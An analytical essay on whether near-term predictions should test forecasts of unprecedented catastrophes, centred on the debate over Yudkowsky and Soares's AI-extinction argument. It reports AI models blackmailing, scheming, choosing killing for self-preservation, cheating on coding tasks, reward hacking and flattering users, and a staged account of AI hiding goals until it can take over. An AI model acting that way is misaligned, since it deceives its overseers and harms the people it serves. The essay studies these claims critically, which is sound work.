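# Should arguments about unprecedented catastrophes be judged by near-term forecasting records?

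## The demand for predictions, the objection, and how much a test can show

Some people forecast catastrophes that have no precedent, such as the end of civilization in a nuclear war or the extinction of humanity by artificial intelligence. Others forecast, often with equal confidence, that no such catastrophe will happen. Neither side can point to earlier instances, and people disagree about how to judge their forecasts. Some hold that anyone who predicts or dismisses such an event should first make near-term predictions, which anyone can check within months or a few years, and should lose credibility if these fail. Others answer that success at near-term predictions may have little to do with being right about the catastrophe. The disagreement is sharpest over one-shot catastrophes, which have no earlier instance and may leave nobody to learn from them.

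The demand for predictions comes from a long run of failed warnings. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) recounts that, within living memory, people have expected industrial technology to ruin civilization through nuclear war, pollution, resource exhaustion, overpopulation and global warming, and that many now expect AI to do so. Civilization has survived so far, but only a surviving civilization could compile such a list. The current dispute is about AI. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu accuse the writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of holding a theory of human extinction from AI that no present observation could count against.

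### The demand

The principle behind the demand comes from Karl Popper's *Science as Falsification* (1963). A theory is falsifiable, and in Popper's sense scientific, only if some possible observation would count decisively against it, and a confirmation counts only when it comes from a prediction that could have gone wrong. Popper, a philosopher of science, recalled the Vienna of 1919, where followers of Marx, Freud and the psychologist Alfred Adler found their theories confirmed in every newspaper and every patient. He once described to Adler a child's case that did not seem to fit Adler's theory, and Adler explained it at once without having seen the child. Popper came to think that this ease was a weakness. Freud's theory and Adler's could each explain both a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and a man who dies trying to save the child. Einstein's theory of gravitation,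 by contrast, implied that light passing near the sun would bend, so that during an eclipse the stars around the sun would seem to have moved slightly outward. Arthur Eddington's expedition found the shift, but the theory would have failed if there had been none.

The demand for near-term predictions has real force when applied to catastrophes. If a theory of coming disaster fits every year in which the disaster doesn't happen, those years don't support it, and neither do the alarming headlines its proponents collect. Asking for near-term predictions makes them say what we should expect to see before the disaster. It also produces a track record, the scored results of a person's past predictions, which can reveal faults that are hard to see in the person's arguments. Someone who says "90%" a hundred times and is right sixty times is overconfident, however good their reasons sounded. Forecasters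 use the term calibration for how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a person's 90% has meant 60% on questions with known answers, a listener has some reason to lower that person's 90% on a question whose answer isn't yet known.

The demand for predictions applies to skeptics too. "It will never happen" is a forecast, and a skeptic who would keep it despite any number of near misses and warning signs holds a view as empty as the alarmist's. The demand, put fairly, can be met. Barnett and colleagues say it would be unreasonable to ask for direct evidence of an unfriendly superintelligence that already exists, and ask instead for testable claims about the systems that come before it.

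### The objection

A forecaster who gets an election wrong can try again at the next one, but extinction can happen only once, and nobody would be left to record that the pessimists were right. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom traces the demand for a record to how people formed their attitudes to danger, which was by trial and error with droughts, wars and epidemics that struck many times. Threats to the survival of the whole species are probably new, apart from asteroid and comet impacts. People developed the habit of waiting to see how a danger behaves by facing dangers that left survivors.

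A theory can also predict an outcome confidently without predicting the steps that lead to it. Yudkowsky and Soares, quoted in Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, compare their forecast to one about a melting ice cube, where nobody can calculate the path each molecule will take but everybody knows how the process ends. Similarly, no physicist can say when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but it will almost certainly do so within an hour.

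Yudkowsky (2024), in *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology*, makes the objection with a fictional investment fraud. The scheme's spokesperson notes that past investors got back 144% of their money after two years, predicts the same for the next investors, and mocks a critic who will say only that the scheme might or might not collapse in that time. The spokesperson's claim is more falsifiable than the critic's, but acting on it would be ruinous. Similarly, the claim that a coin always lands heads has a 50% chance of being refuted by the next toss, while the claim that the coin is fair can't be refuted by either result. This difference in falsifiability is no reason to believe that ordinary coins have two heads.

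However, the comparisons with physics show less than they first seem to. Physicists are sure about the ice cube because people have watched many ice cubes melt, and they learned the half-life by counting decays in a large sample. Quirk fairly complains that the ice cube example suggests the certainty of a natural law. People who know how something ends also usually know a few checkable things about the way there, or about smaller cases of the same mechanism. An astronomer who foresees an asteroid impact, for example, can say where the asteroid will be next Tuesday. So a theorist may reasonably decline a question that a critic has picked at random, but it is harder to excuse having no answer to any near-term question.

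Commenters on *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, a 2026 essay on whether humanity gets a single attempt at controlling superintelligent AI, discussed how much the smaller cases could teach. One defined a critical try as one where the attempt itself is likely to prevent further attempts. Another insisted that people who worry about critical tries accept that earlier trials teach something but doubt that they teach enough. Similarly, telling a painter that selling paintings brings in money does not answer whether this month's sales will cover the rent. Others agreed that the dispute was about how much the trials teach, and complained that the essay gave no quantities.

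### Theories, people and policies

Some of the heat comes from running together three jobs that a prediction can do.

Testing a theory means checking whether what happened was likely under the theory and unlikely under its rivals. The result does not depend on who holds the theory or how well that person forecasts elections.

A good forecasting record across many subjects reflects a person's judgment and habits. It is a reason to take their numbers seriously, but it is unclear how far that trust should extend. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* argues that no model connects laboratory findings about today's AI systems to a figure such as a 15% chance of extinction. During COVID-19, by contrast, researchers could use data on hospital admissions and severity to build models and check them against actual deaths. A forecaster with an excellent record on short-term questions has no such model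 for extinction either, though they may be more willing to admit it.

Governments often have to make policy decisions, such as whether to fund a shelter or license an experiment, before the relevant predictions can be tested. These decisions depend on the probability of disaster, the size of the loss and the cost of the precaution, and the lack of a test does not make the probability zero.

People often confuse whether a forecaster is reliable, whether a theory is true, and whether precautions are justified. If a critic shows that a pessimist called three elections wrong, we have a reason to trust the pessimist less, but the errors don't count against the theory itself. Pessimists can make a similar mistake when they emphasize the billions of lives at stake, which is a reason to take precautions but doesn't make the disaster more likely.

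### Evidence in degrees

Popper's criterion for separating science from everything else shows less than people who invoke it sometimes suppose. Popper wrote that a theory that fails it need not be unimportant or meaningless, and he thought that nearly all scientific theories began as myths that nobody could yet test. A theory can therefore be unfalsifiable without being false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he also distinguished the logic of testing a theory from the practice. In logic, one counter-instance refutes a universal law, but in practice a single conflicting observation never suffices, because the observation may itself be mistaken. Popper also held that unconditional prediction of social developments is impossible, because history is the largely unforeseeable result of what individuals do. That would count equally against unconditional predictions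 of doom and of continued progress.

Another difficulty is that most careful forecasts of catastrophe are probabilities, which no single outcome can falsify. A 10% chance of disaster by 2050, for example, is compatible with a disaster happening by then or not. The usual alternative to falsification is Bayesian reasoning, which treats evidence as a matter of degree. It compares two hypotheses using the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the other is true. Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds.

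Heads is certain if the coin always lands heads and has a probability of one half if the coin is fair, so each head doubles the odds of the first hypothesis against the second, which amounts to one bit of evidence. A single tail has probability zero under the first hypothesis, so observing one refutes it. Popper's refutation is thus the extreme case of a likelihood ratio, and what he called a risky prediction is one with a high ratio, because the predicted event is improbable unless the theory is true. Popper would have disliked this translation into probabilities, because he held that science prefers theories that imply a great deal, and such theories are for that reason improbable.

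Suppose a reader gives a theory of some coming catastrophe a 10% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9. A proponent of the theory names an event that is 60% likely within the year if the theory is true and 50% likely if it is false. If the event happens, the likelihood ratio is 60/50, or 1.2, so the odds become 1.2 to 9 and the reader's probability rises to about 12%. If the event had instead been 90% likely if the theory is true and 10% likely if it is false, the ratio would have been 9, the odds would have become even, and the reader's probability would have risen to 50%.

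| | Weak question | Sharp question |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the event if the theory is true | 60% | 90% |
| Probability of the event if the theory is false | 50% | 10% |
| Belief in the theory if the event happens (from 10%) | 11.8% | 50% |
| Belief in the theory if it does not happen (from 10%) | 8.2% | 1.2% |
| Average evidence per question, if the theory is true | 0.029 bits | 2.54 bits |
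| Questions needed to move the odds from 1:9 to 9:1 | about 220 | two or three |

The last row is based on the evidence needed to move from odds of 1 to 9 to odds of 9 to 1. That multiplies the odds by 81, which takes 6.34 bits. With weak questions, each event that happens adds 0.26 bits and each one that does not subtracts 0.32. Even if the theory is true, four events in ten will not happen, so the average gain is 0.6 × 0.263 − 0.4 × 0.322, or about 0.029 bits a question. At that rate, reaching 6.34 bits takes roughly 220 questions. A sharp question adds or subtracts 3.17 bits and, if the theory is true, favors it nine times in ten. The average gain is then 2.54 bits, so two or three questions are enough.

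The estimate of 220 questions is optimistic because it assumes the questions are independent, and near-term questions about one subject rarely are. If twenty of them depend on the same election or the same company's budget, they carry little more information than one. The estimate also assumes that the two sides agree the probabilities are 60% and 50%. If the true probability is 55% whichever side is right, the results show nothing. Such errors matter less when the two probabilities are far apart. If a 90-to-10 split should have been 80 to 20, each result still changes the odds by a factor of four.

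Scoring rules turn the same information into scores for forecasters. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Under both rules, forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. The penalty for giving 0% to an event that then occurs is infinite under the logarithmic score but only 1 under the Brier score. Suppose the catastrophe theory is true, its holder forecasts accordingly, and a skeptic forecasts as though it were false. On weak questions, the holder's average Brier score is 0.24 and the skeptic's is 0.25, a difference too small to distinguish from luck in a short contest. On sharp questions, the averages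 are 0.09 and 0.73. With logarithms to base 2, the gap between their logarithmic scores on any question equals the number of bits that the answer contributes.

A person could therefore build a good record on hundreds of questions that provide almost no test of the catastrophe theory. The early payouts in Yudkowsky's fable have the same problem, because an honest fund pays its early investors and a fraudulent one does too, to attract more. The value of near-term forecasts as a test depends on whether sharp questions exist. A sharp question concerns an event that follows from the mechanism of the catastrophe and that people who reject the theory consider unlikely, and both sides have to agree on the question before they know the answer. Popper likewise wrote that scientists must lay down the criteria of refutation in advance.

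### When no test is available

Sometimes nobody can find a sharp question in time, and the only evidence is an argument. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, deal with this situation. A scientist who calculates the probability of a disaster has really calculated it on the assumption that the argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the soundness of the argument. Then

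P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The calculation gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion, the chance that the argument has a hidden flaw is one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe if it does is also one in a thousand. The total probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the original figure, and practically all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

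The chance of a flaw is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of biomedical papers which estimated that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They sort the possible flaws into theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin's theory was flawed because the physics of his day lacked radioactivity, and he put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test left a reaction out of their model, so they predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. NASA lost a spacecraft in 1999 through a calculation error, after one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

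Their main case is the particle collider. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider started work at Brookhaven, some people feared that it might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that would convert the rest of the planet into itself. Physicists answered that cosmic rays have produced similar collisions throughout the universe without destroying the stars, and one influential analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year. The analysis took about 30 steps. An error rate of one in ten thousand per step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one mistake, more than a million times the risk that the analysis was meant to bound. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom did find a mistake. They noticed that the Earth's survival is poor evidence of safety, since observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Their corrected bound was even lower, below one in a trillion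 per year, but the collider had already been running for five years when the flaw in the safety argument was corrected.

The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave a better defense of the Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, against the fear that it would create dangerous black holes. They made three arguments in sequence. First, such black holes should evaporate. Second, if they did not, they should be unable to shed their electric charge, and cosmic rays would long ago have made charged ones that stuck in the Earth or the stars. Third, if they were both stable and neutral, either they would need longer than the planet's natural lifetime to consume it, or they would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. Each argument provides partial protection if the one before it fails. Ord and colleagues admired this defense but still thought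 it insufficient. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, with 6.5 billion people at risk, then even with a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a flaw, the probability of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%, and nobody had argued for a number that low. Mangano, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human reasoning is reliable enough to support such a figure once the chance of error in the reasoning is included.

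The collider has since run without destroying anything. That is very weak evidence about who was right in 2008, because risks of one in a billion and one in ten thousand both make survival nearly certain, so the likelihood ratio between them is about 1.

The same formula applies to very high estimates. Ord and colleagues note that doubt about an argument lowers them just as it raises very low ones. Suppose somebody argues that a catastrophe is 99% likely. If the argument has a 30% chance of containing a serious flaw, and the catastrophe would be 5% likely if it did, the overall probability is about 71%. Long informal arguments about unprecedented events could easily deserve a larger allowance for error than 30%, which would lower the estimate further.

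The method's weak point is P(X | not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues concede that hardly anyone has any idea what this value should be for the collider, and a determined pessimist could use a large one to forbid anything. They discuss the worry that we could never rule out that dropping a pencil would end the world. They answer that without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel. This answer works for the pencil but helps less when some experts find a mechanism plausible and others find it fanciful, as in the cases people argue about.

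The formula also shows how much a near-term test can change the probability of catastrophe. Suppose the reader who gives a catastrophe theory a 10% chance thinks catastrophe is 95% likely if the theory is true and 1% likely, by some other route, if it is false. That reader's probability of catastrophe is 10.4%. Success on one sharp question would raise it to 48%, while failure would lower it to about 2%, with nearly half of the remaining risk unrelated to the theory. A 2% risk would still be high enough to matter for some decisions.

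Ord and colleagues recommend remedies such as independent replication and having a "red team" try to demonstrate the risk while a "blue team" assesses it. They also suggest testing the argument on lesser disasters. If an engineer's model puts a reactor meltdown at once in ten thousand years, it usually also implies a rate of smaller faults, which inspectors can check within a year or two. If their count is far from that rate, the meltdown figure loses its support, whether it was meant to alarm people or reassure them.

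## Yudkowsky, Soares and the charge that their theory cannot be tested

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and Nate Soares is its president. They believe that if anyone uses anything like today's methods to build an AI far smarter than humanity, it will kill everyone. Their theory is that a capable enough AI will pursue goals, that training cannot reliably give it the goals its makers intend, and that people would not survive its pursuit of almost any other goal. They published this case as a book in 2025, years after critics began asking for testable predictions.

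### The request for a successful prediction

Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, debated the theory in a series of written conversations in 2021, with Soares as moderator. Ngo agreed that some kinds of advanced AI would be very dangerous but did not share Yudkowsky's confidence. Much of that confidence came from expected utility theory, a mathematical account of choice. In this theory, an agent gives each possible outcome a value, multiplies the value by the probability that an action will bring the outcome about, and takes the action with the highest total. Yudkowsky expects any AI that can solve many unfamiliar problems to work roughly like this, and so to steer the world toward whatever it values. Ngo asked which successful predictions people had made with expected utility theory.

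Yudkowsky pointed to the Apollo program. Humans evolved to survive on the savanna but could also reach the moon, which makes sense if success at many tasks comes from a general ability to plan. Ngo wanted an example that people had predicted in advance. Yudkowsky answered that such examples are rare because the theory's consequences already look like common sense. He said that evolutionary psychology implies people will enjoy sex, but skeptics give it no credit because everybody knew that. Utility theory similarly implies that people will look for another way to make money if a regulation blocks one.

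Ngo objected that people have often overestimated how well an elegant theory fits the data they already have, and he thought that predictions which could fail were almost the only reliable protection. He found it strange that a theory could have such strong implications for things nobody can yet check, but none for things people can check now. Yudkowsky replied that there are only two major examples of general optimization to learn from, natural selection and human beings, and that anyone who refuses to reason from them will rely on some other theory without admitting it. He compared himself to a person lost in a forest without a map who still has to guess which way is north.

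The comparison is fair, but Yudkowsky added that it would be a mistake to walk on as confidently as if one had a map. By that standard, his own numbers are hard to defend. Kraus (2025) recalls in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that Yudkowsky once gave the journalist Kevin Roose a 99.5% chance of dying because of AI.

Yudkowsky also admitted that he had failed to foresee how AI would develop. In 2008 he had argued that AI would become powerful through recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly redesigns itself to be smarter. Instead, companies first trained neural networks on far more computer chips. He described his argument as correct but about the wrong subject, since self-improvement could still come later. Ngo answered that the argument had depended on an unstated assumption that nothing else would come along and make it less relevant, and that with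 this assumption included it was incorrect. Yudkowsky accepted the point. Any theory of catastrophe can likewise be right about a mechanism and still give a bad forecast because something else happens first.

In a later conversation, Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether he had made any predictions between 2008 and 2015 about what AI would be able to do before it reached general human ability. Yudkowsky could not think of any and said that his theory gave him no reason to know such things. He did say that he expected AI to have little effect on economic output until it was powerful enough to bypass the human economy. He also said it would be odd if the world spent a long time with AIs that could converse like people and run companies but were still poor at science.

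Ngo suggested another test, a language model that could hold its own in a debate with an economics professor. Yudkowsky thought a model could do this by rearranging arguments from the internet, without any ability to do science. Even well-reviewed scientific papers would not settle the question for him, because he believed that reviewers approve a lot of empty work. Ngo remarked that this made it harder to find tests on which they would predict different results. The clearest prediction in the dialogues was Yudkowsky's aside that general AI would kill everyone before companies commercialized self-driving cars. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, so the prediction has failed, unless he meant it as a figure of speech.

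John Wentworth, another AI researcher, offered the kind of prediction Ngo wanted in the comments. A bacterium can often turn substance A into substance B and also turn B back into A. Doing both at once wastes energy, so the cell should suppress one of the reactions. Utility theory extends this to the whole network of reactions: it should be possible to give every substance a value such that the cell suppresses any reaction whose ingredients are worth more in total than its products. The value of stored fat, for example, should be a weighted sum of what the fat would be worth in the various environments the organism may face next. Wentworth had seen no experiments on this. He said that biologists who found an exception should look for a benefit to the cell that they had overlooked, and that if there was none, the theory would be in serious trouble.

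Ngo welcomed the example. But people who expect AI to be safe also expect bacteria to waste little, because natural selection selects against waste, so a successful prediction would barely help decide between the two views of AI. Yudkowsky thought that Ngo was asking for the wrong thing. He argued that nobody had demanded a discovery from calculus before Newton applied it to the planets, and that the proper question was whether the planets moved as the equations required. Ngo complained that outside a few artificial settings utility theory had become a metaphor, as if someone applied fluid dynamics to the economy because money flows. Both remarks imply that the theory's relevance depends on whether trained AI systems behave like the agents it describes, which researchers can investigate.

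### Yudkowsky's earlier forecasts

In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that humanity would not survive AI and could only try to die with dignity. Ben Garfinkel's reply, *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), lists Yudkowsky's past forecasts to argue that readers should not trust his probabilities more than those of others who have studied the subject at length.

In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology, able to build things atom by atom, to arrive by 2010 and to cause human extinction by default. In 2001 he apparently believed that his small team would produce an AI beyond human level between 2005 and 2020, most likely around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers in a basement writing an AI that could rewrite itself. He thought it at least plausible that economic output would then grow by twenty orders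 of magnitude in not much more than a week. Hanson gave more weight to computing power and data, which have since been central to AI progress. Garfinkel also criticizes Yudkowsky for treating his early arguments about AI risk as nearly decisive, relying too heavily on theorems about coherent choice, and never publicly taking account of this mixed record.

Garfinkel called the examples cherry-picked, and critics agreed. One pointed out that Yudkowsky had long since disowned everything he wrote in 2001 or earlier, and that the forecast about his team came with the words "only a guess". The same critic noted that Yudkowsky still holds the later views on the list, so anyone who counts them as errors has already decided that he is wrong. Another argued that pioneers will always have a mixed record, and that most people with a clean record have never made a large claim. Garfinkel later conceded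 that he should have explained how he found the examples, and that he had not argued enough for his conclusion about deference.

A list of misses cannot show how well calibrated somebody is, because it leaves out the hits. Two clear failures would be a bad result out of four confident forecasts but a good one out of forty. The nanotechnology forecast still deserves more attention than a random error, since it too predicted that a new technology would soon wipe people out by default. Garfinkel was also right to separate originality from reliability, because the first person to notice a danger may well overstate it. But these points concern how far to trust Yudkowsky's numbers, which matters less to a reader who can follow the argument about AI.

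### Predicting the end but not the way there

Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, made a similar complaint about the theory in 2024. By his account, several people at MIRI put the chance of doom this century above 80% unless the world paused AI development, while he put it below 20%. He wrote that MIRI's researchers rarely made new predictions about events before the disaster, and that anyone with a model good enough to justify such confidence should be able to make some. Yudkowsky usually answers that endpoints are easier to predict than the steps toward them, which Barnett called a cop-out.

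One defender argued that people can predict that Stockfish, a chess program, will beat a human even though they can't predict its moves. Barnett replied that the comparison assumes a contest with two sides, an AI that wants to win, and a result in which its gain is humanity's loss. The rules of chess guarantee these conditions, but whether they hold for AI is the point in dispute. Another commenter observed that those who foresaw millions of COVID-19 infections by the fifth month also had a figure for the second month.

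A third argued from probability theory that MIRI's view must have been testable all along. A person's present confidence in a theory has to equal the average of the confidence they expect to have after each possible result of an observation, weighted by how likely each result is. Suppose someone gives a theory a 50% chance and is about to see one of two equally likely results. If the first would raise their confidence to 60%, the second must lower it to 40%. So if MIRI's researchers grew more confident as they watched AI develop, some other course of events should have made them less confident. It is therefore reasonable to ask them what that was, though it can't be worked out from the argument itself.

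### The fund that had always paid

Yudkowsky's 2024 essay about a fictional investment fraud is his fullest answer to these demands. The fund's spokesperson presents its promise of large profits as pure observation, with no theory involved. A character called the Epistemologist replies that people have observed only that past investors made large profits. They have not observed that the next investors will too, or that the first fact implies the second. That inference depends on a theory that the fund's manager is honest and invests well. The rival theory, that he pays old investors with new investors' money, explains the past profits just as well. Investors cannot observe whether he is honest, so neither theory is more empirical than the other.

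A Scientist in the story suggests that we should extend observations only to the context in which we made them. The Epistemologist answers that people can draw contexts however they like. Someone could object that every measurement of the electron's mass was made before 2025 and refuse to apply the results to later years. A critic of the fund could likewise say that frauds pay out in one phase and keep the money in another. To choose between theories that fit the same payments, one has to look at the rest of the world, where earning a steady 20% a year is extremely hard and dishonest managers are not rare.

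Knowledge of the wider world also settles the case of the coin that supposedly always lands heads. If one coin in a million has two heads, a run of ten heads multiplies the odds that a particular coin is two-headed by 1,024, which still leaves the chance at only about one in a thousand. The chance is that low even though any of the ten flips could have refuted the two-headed theory. Yudkowsky also gives the example of a person running blindly toward a cliff. Nobody can say whether the runner will be dead in five seconds, but that uncertainty does not support the bolder theory that the runner will fly.

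Yudkowsky then describes five stages of AI. In the first, the models are too simple for their good behavior to mean much. In the second, they talk openly about foolish plans to wipe people out, until the companies train them to stop. In the third, they have more coherent goals, which training may still be able to remove. In the fourth, they know what their makers want to see and hide the rest. In the fifth, they expect to win, and they act. Somebody who concludes from today's friendly models that a superintelligence will be friendly is making the same leap as the spokesperson.

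The analogy works for the fourth stage. A model that knew it was being observed and had reason to wait would behave well whether or not its goals were hostile, so its good behavior would not be evidence either way. But the fable is persuasive largely because readers know that funds with such returns are usually frauds, so they side with the Epistemologist. Nobody has a comparable record of how often training produces an AI that conceals hostile goals, which is the question in dispute. Barnett and colleagues make the point with a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies could be part of a plot to poison everyone, and a poisoner would smile just as kindly, but no one should believe there is a plot without specific evidence.

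The fable also leaves out auditors, who can examine the fund's books when investors cannot learn anything from the payouts. Researchers can likewise study models before companies have trained away the alarming talk, or look for hidden goals in a model's internal workings. On Yudkowsky's own account, models in the second and third stages cannot yet hide much, so what researchers see in them ought to count as evidence. His principle about hidden steps also applies to his own reasoning from human evolution to the goals of future AI, because nobody has observed that step either.

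It is unclear whether many people argue like the spokesperson. One reviewer of the essay looked in 2024 for anyone who claimed that AI would not kill everyone because it had not done so yet, and found nobody. Another thought the argument had been common in public debate but had become rarer.

### The book and its six examples

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* separates easy calls about the future from hard ones. Yudkowsky and Soares do not predict when superintelligence will arrive or by what route, because they regard those as hard calls. They think it is an easy call that everyone will die if someone builds it with current methods.

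They also argue that experience with today's systems may not help. Before a certain point, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction. After that point, it could do so. Engineers can test their control methods only before that point, but the methods have to work on the first try after it. In online material that accompanies the book, which Kraus quotes, they compare this to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars after testing it only on Earth.

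Barnett and colleagues, whose company Mechanize works to automate labor and so has a stake in the argument, see no reason to expect a sharp gap. They point out that many things lie between a powerless agent and one that can conquer the world. Microsoft, for example, is hard to shut down but cannot wipe out humanity. If AI passes through such intermediate stages, developers can find and fix faults along the way, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Kraus thinks the book does not make clear why the gap should be so sharp, and suggests that Yudkowsky and Soares may expect machine intelligence to leap ahead as human intelligence did when our ancestors' brains grew. That would be a claim about how AI develops, so evidence could count against it.

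The book's online appendix offers six kinds of behavior in existing models as support:

- Claude Opus 4, a model made by Anthropic, blackmailed, schemed, wrote computer worms and left messages for itself.
- Several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves, in an imaginary scenario that Anthropic had set up.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on programming tasks.
- Grok, the model of Elon Musk's company xAI, made wildly antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
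- ChatGPT began to flatter its users excessively after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

Yudkowsky and Soares write that blackmail, cheating, flattery and antisemitism by AIs are just what one would expect if AIs have alien drives, and that these behaviors conflict with the idea that making AIs nice is easy. Barnett and colleagues reply that the behaviors are all distinctly human, so they fit a theory of human drives better. They add that the behaviors are rare, and that millions of people use these systems every day without finding them plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer in their book that companies train chatbots to sound friendly, so friendly talk reveals little about what is going on inside. Barnett and colleagues take this answer as proof that no observation could count against the theory.

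The charge is too strong. Suppose that misbehavior of this sort had a 90% chance of appearing by 2025 if AI is hard to align, meaning hard to give the goals its makers intend, and a 50% chance if it is easy. Its appearance would favor "hard" by 1.8 to 1, and its absence would have favored "easy" by 5 to 1. Yudkowsky and Soares may reasonably treat a blackmail attempt as more informative than a polite conversation, because polite conversations are likely whether alignment is hard or easy. But they would have had to lower their confidence if no model had ever misbehaved. The list therefore tests one part of the theory, though it does not help much with the further claims that the drives are alien or that they would lead a more capable system to kill everyone.

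A commenter who signs as S.K. published a point-by-point answer to the essay. S.K. argues that some of the models' habits look strange by human standards, such as GPT-4o's obsession with spirals and the "spiritual bliss" that Claude models drift into when they talk to each other. S.K. traces Grok's outburst to the company's instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims, rather than to a user's deliberate attempt to break its safeguards. S.K. also doubts that human drives would be much comfort, given what ordinary Germans came to support under the Nazis. On the absence of plots against people, S.K. replies that no existing model could survive without them, so a model that wanted to be rid of them would gain nothing by trying.

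If no model has a reason to rebel until it can win, as this last reply holds, then the absence of rebellion so far is evidence of neither safety nor danger. The reply protects the theory from the objection, but the case for the theory then has to rest on other evidence.

Two readers who commented on a repost of the essay by Barnett and colleagues raised further objections. One wrote that preferences need not be alien to be dangerous, since a single human with overwhelming power would be a threat too. This is a good objection to taking reassurance from the theory of human drives, but it replaces the book's argument with a different one. The other reader disputed that MIRI deserves credit for predicting the faults of modern AI. In 1998 researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding toward a goal but forgot to penalize riding away from it, and the program learned to ride in circles. A Lego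 robot in a 2004 paper earned its reward for staying on a track by moving back and forth along one straight stretch. AI researchers of every opinion knew that systems exploit badly designed rewards, so a model that cheats on a programming task is not evidence for Yudkowsky's theory over theirs.

Barnett and colleagues also dispute the book's comparison of AI training with evolution. Evolution can change only an animal's genes, which contain nothing the animal learns in its lifetime. Gradient descent, the usual training method for neural networks, adjusts every connection in the network directly. They conclude that training should shape an AI's values more predictably than evolution shaped ours, much as children raised where everyone condemns lending at interest come to condemn it. One commenter replied that developers write a fairly simple rule for scoring and updating the network rather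 than choosing each connection, and that a rule of that size would easily fit into DNA. Here the two sides do expect different things, because they disagree about how closely a model's conduct in new situations will follow from its training.

### Signs that had not appeared by 2025

Skeptics also make predictions, and some treat the lack of warning signs as a refutation. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, lists three things that the extinction argument requires and that nobody had observed by November 2025: sustained self-improvement by an AI, autonomous strategic awareness, and lethal misalignment that resists correction. The mathematician I. J. Good described runaway self-improvement in 1965, and El Louadi argues that sixty years without it should make us more skeptical of a near-term catastrophe.

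The absence of the signs counts against the theory, but how much depends on how likely they were to appear by now if the theory is true. Suppose they had a 10% chance of appearing by November 2025 if the theory is true, and no chance if it is false. A reader who had given the theory a 10% chance of being true should then lower that to about 9%. Only someone who had expected the signs much earlier, as Yudkowsky did in 2001, would have to lower their belief more. Most of the sixty years hardly matter, because computers then came nowhere near the abilities that Good had in mind.

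El Louadi also offers more direct evidence, but it is weaker than it looks. He reports that yearly gains on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for AI models, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending on research rose steeply. Scores cannot exceed 100%, so gains must shrink as models approach the maximum, even if their abilities keep growing as fast as before. He also says that rates of catastrophic failure have fallen by orders of magnitude each year, but he cites no measurements. Neither he nor Yudkowsky and Soares said beforehand what flattery by AI models would show, so each side could read it as support for its own view. Yudkowsky and Soares count it as a sign of alien drives, while El Louadi sees excessive deference to people, the opposite of what the extinction argument would lead us to expect.

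### What would count against each side

El Louadi names three observations that would count against his view. Barnett and colleagues are less specific. They expect developers to keep finding and fixing faults as AI grows more capable, so they would be wrong if faults became harder to correct or if models learned to hide them. But they do not say how many such failures, or how serious, would change their minds.

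Yudkowsky told Ngo in 2021 that his model, unlike Ngo's, ruled out AI that is powerful enough to matter but does not plan toward outcomes in the way Yudkowsky fears. Soares suggested in the same conversation that one question whose answer would change someone's view of the larger issue was whether there would be a fairly long period of AI that is not yet dangerous. Researchers could study such systems and learn to align them before the dangerous kind arrived. But Yudkowsky has seldom put dates or probabilities on such questions, apart from a bet with the researcher Paul Christiano on AI and competition mathematics.

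The book illustrates its argument with a story about an AI called Sable. Kraus notes that Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, by the time its training ends, and it goes on to take over the world. Sable's danger comes from more than its mathematical ability, and Yudkowsky and Soares never said that any AI this good at mathematics would be beyond human control. An AI that proved the hypothesis and stayed under control would therefore not count against the book.

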